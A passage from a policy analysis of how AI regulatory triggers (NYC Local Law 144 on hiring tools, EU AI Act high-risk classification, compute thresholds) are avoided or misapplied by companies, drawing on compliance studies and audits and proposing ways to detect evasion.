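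Detection requires data from several employers about the same people. The software firm may have records from all its customers, though its contracts may not let it combine them. The laboratory sees requests but usually not outcomes. A regulator could ask for both sets of data, with proper protection for the applicants. The Omnibus removes one obstacle by allowing providers and deployers of a wider range of systems and models to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

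An experiment could help decide who should prevent the problem. Researchers would send the same 1,000 qualified CVs to five ranking products built on Heron and count the applicants whom all five rejected. They would then change one part at a time and count again.

| Change | If the count falls to 10 | If it stays near 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Each software firm rewrites its instructions and adapts Heron differently | The software firms can prevent most of it | The cause lies elsewhere |
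| Four of the products switch to other laboratories' models | Heron is a major cause, and its laboratory should look for the fault | The models share a fault, or the products share a design |
| The employers change the criteria they ask for | The employers can prevent most of it | The cause lies further up the chain |

If several changes each help, the cheapest should usually come first. If none helps, the models have probably all learned the same prejudice from similar data, and no single company could then remove it by switching suppliers. An employer could still limit the damage by having a person read a random sample of the rejected applications. If each of the five employers independently picked 10 per cent of its rejections to read, an applicant whom the ranking wrongly rejected at all five would have about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that a person read at least one of their applications.

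## How each test is avoided or misapplied

The company that a trigger would bind is usually the first to decide whether it applies. An employer judges how much a score influenced its hiring, a software firm writes down what its product is for, and a laboratory adds up its own training compute. Each knows the facts better than a regulator does, and each usually saves money if the trigger doesn't apply. The longest record of how companies make this decision comes from New York City's law on hiring tools.

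### Local Law 144

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool that does badly in the audit.

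The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, spelled out those words in its final rule. An employer meets the test if it does any of these things:

- It relies solely on the tool's output.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
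- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview 60 per cent. The law does not cover the software, because the interview counts for more. If the employer instead splits the interview into three criteria (skill, communication and experience) at 20 per cent each, the software score has the largest weight and the law applies, even though every applicant's total could be the same.

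Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The city, however, says it changed the definition in December 2022 "to ensure greater focus" but then widened the part about technique in the final version. Groves and colleagues also point out that two employers can use the same model from the same vendor and have different duties, because those duties depend on how each organises its hiring. Applicants can't see how an employer organises its hiring.

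### 391 employers and 18 audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an attempt to find out how many employers were obeying the law, which took effect in July 2023. That autumn, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might.

| | Employers checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
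|---|---|---|---|
| Had jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The researchers call this "null compliance" rather than mass disobedience, because an outsider can't tell why the students found nothing on an employer's website, and only some of the possible reasons are violations. The employer might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have sent its notices by email, put its audit where the students didn't find it, or kept a bad result to itself.

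The compliance rate is unknown because the number of employers the law covers is missing. If half of the 391 employers used a covered tool, the 18 audits would mean that about 9 per cent of covered employers had complied. If only 5 per cent used one, the rate would be about 92 per cent. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

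Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously good. In American employment practice, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's is a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that line. Yet auditors told the same research group that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 80 per cent.

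This is the best evidence of deliberate avoidance, though it concerns the duty to publish rather than the test for whether the law applies. The motive is that a published audit could help someone bring a discrimination claim for more than the maximum penalty for breaking the law, which the researchers calculate at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in a search that continued until November 2024. The audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, although an industry report found that over 98 per cent of those companies used software to track applicants. Some of that software may only store applications, so the gap doesn't measure evasion. Past compliance is hard to check because the city keeps no public collection of audits and some employers replaced old audits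 with new ones at the same web address.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data could hide a poor result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women, so the selection rate for women is 82 per cent of the rate for men. If another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool selected 5 of them, the true rate for women is 46 in 120, or about 77 per cent of the rate for men.

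### What the Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

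They also telephoned the city's helpline to test the complaints system, and 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told the city council that the department had received few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance if most calls don't reach the department, and an applicant who never receives a notice may not know there is anything to complain about. Mayuga also said that the department had no expertise in AI and had received no new money to enforce the law.

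All 32 companies the department checked had already published audits, so an employer that wrongly declared itself exempt ran less risk of inspection than one that published a flawed audit. The department didn't fully remove this bad incentive. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells services for bias audits, report that it declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint or to study why complaints were so rare. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but an office that waits for complaints would probably see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

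The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more staff, a research and analytics division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The change will matter most for this law if the department starts questioning employers that have published nothing.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

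An employer can also escape some effect tests by putting a person between the software and the decision. Recent experiments have produced mixed results on whether that person changes the outcome.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice favoured candidates of one race, people favoured them too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some followed biased advice even though they thought it was poor.

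*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. It compares an AI's recommendations of job candidates with what recruiters did after seeing them, using a gender fairness score where higher is better. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. Recruiters' choices among those recommendations scored 0.791, and candidates they found by searching without recommendations scored 0.813. The fairest results came when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then searched for themselves.

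Those recruiters were clearly not approving whatever they saw. But they could look for other candidates, which an officer with 90 seconds per loan application cannot do. The two studies also measure different things, since a fairer gender balance doesn't show that recruiters spotted the candidates the AI had misjudged. Together they suggest that a reviewer's independence depends a good deal on how the employer sets up the job, which a legal test based only on whether a person was involved won't take into account.

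Proving in court that a reviewer deferred too much is even harder. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that a court would need to know what the unbiased decision would have been, and questions such as fairness in hiring may have no agreed answer. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

An employer could produce better evidence by planting errors. It might mix 40 fictitious applications into a recruiter's pile, 20 with a sensible score and 20 with an absurd one. A recruiter who overrules 15 of the absurd scores and 1 of the sensible ones is reviewing them, while one who overrules only 1 of each is approving scores without checking them. None of the laws on automated decisions described earlier specifies such a test.

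### Sorting real systems under the EU Act

The EU's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so nobody yet has a record of companies avoiding them. Researchers have instead tried to classify real systems.

appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) did this for more than 100 systems used in companies, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. It classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40 per cent. The hard cases included systems in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. Another early study, *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), applied the original draft to AI products and projects in Germany. It found that the Act would regulate only about 30 per cent of them, and that it was often unclear whether a provision applied.

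The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the newer and much larger study, covers 628 German AI start-ups and dates from after the Act entered into force. The researchers combined legal expertise, classification by a language model and human checks, but could not classify 69 of the start-ups.

| | Systems in companies, 2023 | German start-ups, after the Act |
|---|---|---|
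| High-risk | 18% | 23% (142) |
| Not high-risk | 42% | 66% (417, of which 147 have transparency duties) |
| Unclear | 40% | 11% (69) |
| High-risk if every unclear case counts | 58% | 34% (211) |

The second column counts each start-up once, by its riskiest use, so it probably overstates the share of high-risk products. The final text may be clearer than the drafts, but the samples differ too much to show this. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that the 2023 classifications came before the exemptions for minor tasks. Those exemptions would move some systems out of the high-risk class, but they would also add a new question to argue about.

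The last row matters most for self-assessment. If every provider with an unclear case in the 2023 sample decided in its own favour, the share of systems classed as high-risk would fall from 58 per cent to 18 per cent, without anyone lying. Among the start-ups, it would fall from 34 per cent to 23 per cent. The people who classified these systems also had nothing to gain from either answer, whereas a provider assessing its own system does.

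### A narrow purpose and an exemption on file

According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts with what the system is for, "as specified by the provider". This gives a provider two ways to avoid a high-risk classification.

A firm can avoid the test by describing a purpose that isn't on the Act's list. Suppose it sells software that "helps human resources teams organise documents" and lets users sort those documents by "relevance". If a recruiter sorts 300 CVs and reads the top ten, the software has screened applicants, even though the brochure doesn't mention selection. The Commission would read the advertising too, so this works only if the whole company describes the software's purpose the same way.

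The provider can instead admit the listed use and claim an exemption, but it must still register the system in the EU's database.

Registration therefore exposes firms that admit to a listed use and claim an exemption, but not firms that deny having a listed use at all, because they have nothing to register. New York's problem could recur if officials check the companies on the register and miss those that never signed up. Authorities could guard against this by searching app stores and trade fairs for recruitment products and comparing them with the database. These checks need no special access.

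The exemptions also depend on facts that the provider reports. A system that profiles people can't be exempt, so a provider has a reason to describe its processing as something else. Early evidence from the EU's own institutions is also self-reported. When the EDPS (2025), which supervises their handling of personal data, mapped their AI systems, they reported little profiling among those that might be on the high-risk list. Those reports may be accurate, but they can't show whether the institutions applied the definition of profiling correctly.

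### Systems that nobody counted as AI

Technique tests should be the easiest to apply honestly, because a developer knows how it built its software, though the user may not. New York State asks its agencies to report their AI systems and defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that directly affects the public by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. New York Focus found that several high-profile programmes were missing from the resulting inventory.

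BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* describes an earlier audit by the Comptroller of four state agencies. One had exempted its facial recognition from AI review, and another wasn't sure whether its tool was covered. New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). None of these agencies had a profit to protect, so the omissions look more like confusion or inattention, and a wider definition wouldn't fix either.

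Deliberate avoidance of a technique test is so far mostly a prediction. It could happen under Local Law 144, which covers a scoring tool only if a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their weights. If a manager decides that each year of unbroken employment is worth ten points, Local Law 144 does not cover the score, even if the manager chose that rule to keep out mothers returning to work. A vendor could also use a model to learn the weights, then round them off and present them as company policy. An inspector would need the development records to discover this, since the finished formula would look the same as one written by a person.

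### Reported compute and reworded thresholds

The amount of compute used to train a model is a matter of fact, but the evidence is in the developer's own logs and chip records. Outsiders can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data, but leading laboratories often publish neither.

A developer near a compute threshold can stay below it without falsifying anything, by choosing which operations to count. Suppose it uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data. The first two add up to 9.5 × 10²⁵, just below the American threshold of 10²⁶. Adding the synthetic data gives 1.05 × 10²⁶, just above it. California's SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so the developer would have a respectable argument for the lower figure. Distilling a larger model offers a bigger reduction in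 the counted total. Both methods follow from the wording of the laws, but the prediction that developers will use them is based on incentives rather than a known example.

Anthropic publicly reworded its upper biological threshold in 2026. That doesn't prove evasion, because the old wording was probably too broad. But when a company changes a rule as a model reaches it, the change looks the same to outsiders whether the company is fixing a flawed rule or avoiding one that should apply.

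SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A stronger rule would apply new wording only to models whose training starts after the change, or require the company to assess the current model under both versions and publish both results. If the results differed, readers could judge the company's reasons knowing how the change affected the model's assessment.

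### Which answers an outsider can check

| | What an outsider would need | If a company wrongly stays out | If a company is wrongly included | Evidence of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Development records | The system may escape every later test | Usually little more than time spent reading the later tests | Public bodies have missed systems; deliberate switching is predicted |
| Capability, by compute | Chip or cloud records | A dangerous model may go untested | Published documents, evaluations or stronger security | Rewording is documented, with disputed motives; undercounting is predicted |
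| Use | Sales material and the product itself | Thousands of people may face an unchecked system | A formal assessment and technical documentation | Predicted, since the EU duties haven't begun |
| Effect | Records of how each decision was made | Applicants lose notices, explanations or a bias audit | Notices, explanations or a yearly audit | Narrowing of the definition and unpublished audits are documented |

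A use test does best on the first question, because a provider has to advertise its product to buyers. An effect test does worst, because the evidence is spread across thousands of small decisions made in other people's offices. New York's researchers couldn't even establish how many employers the law covered. A compute test falls in between, since the records are secret but few, and a regulator with access could check every frontier developer in the country.

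Misjudging a system's capability could do by far the most harm, although such a mistake is the least likely to matter in any one case. A hiring tool that a test misses does limited harm to each person but can go on doing it for years. The potential harm from capability errors is a reason to spend inspection money on frontier developers first, even though an effect test is probably easier to avoid than a capability test.

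The evidence supports only "probably", because researchers have studied one effect test closely and the other tests hardly at all. The most useful data would come from companies that say they are exempt. The city could pick 200 such employers at random, use its legal powers to see how much weight they give their tools, and count how many wrongly claim the exemption. If 20 did, the estimated error rate would be 10 per cent, give or take 4 points. From 2028, EU authorities could do the same with providers that claim an exemption and, separately, with recruitment products that never appeared in the database. Auditors could also recount the compute of every model reported within a factor of two of a threshold.

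Such inspections would measure wrong answers but not intent. To detect intent, researchers could check whether cases cluster just outside a legal threshold, as economists do with incomes just below a tax band. If many employers give software 49 per cent of the weight and few give it 51, or if laboratories keep finishing models at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, they are probably trying to stay below the threshold. The evidence would be more convincing with figures from before each law took effect. For New York, researchers would need to ask employers how much weight they gave their tools in 2022.
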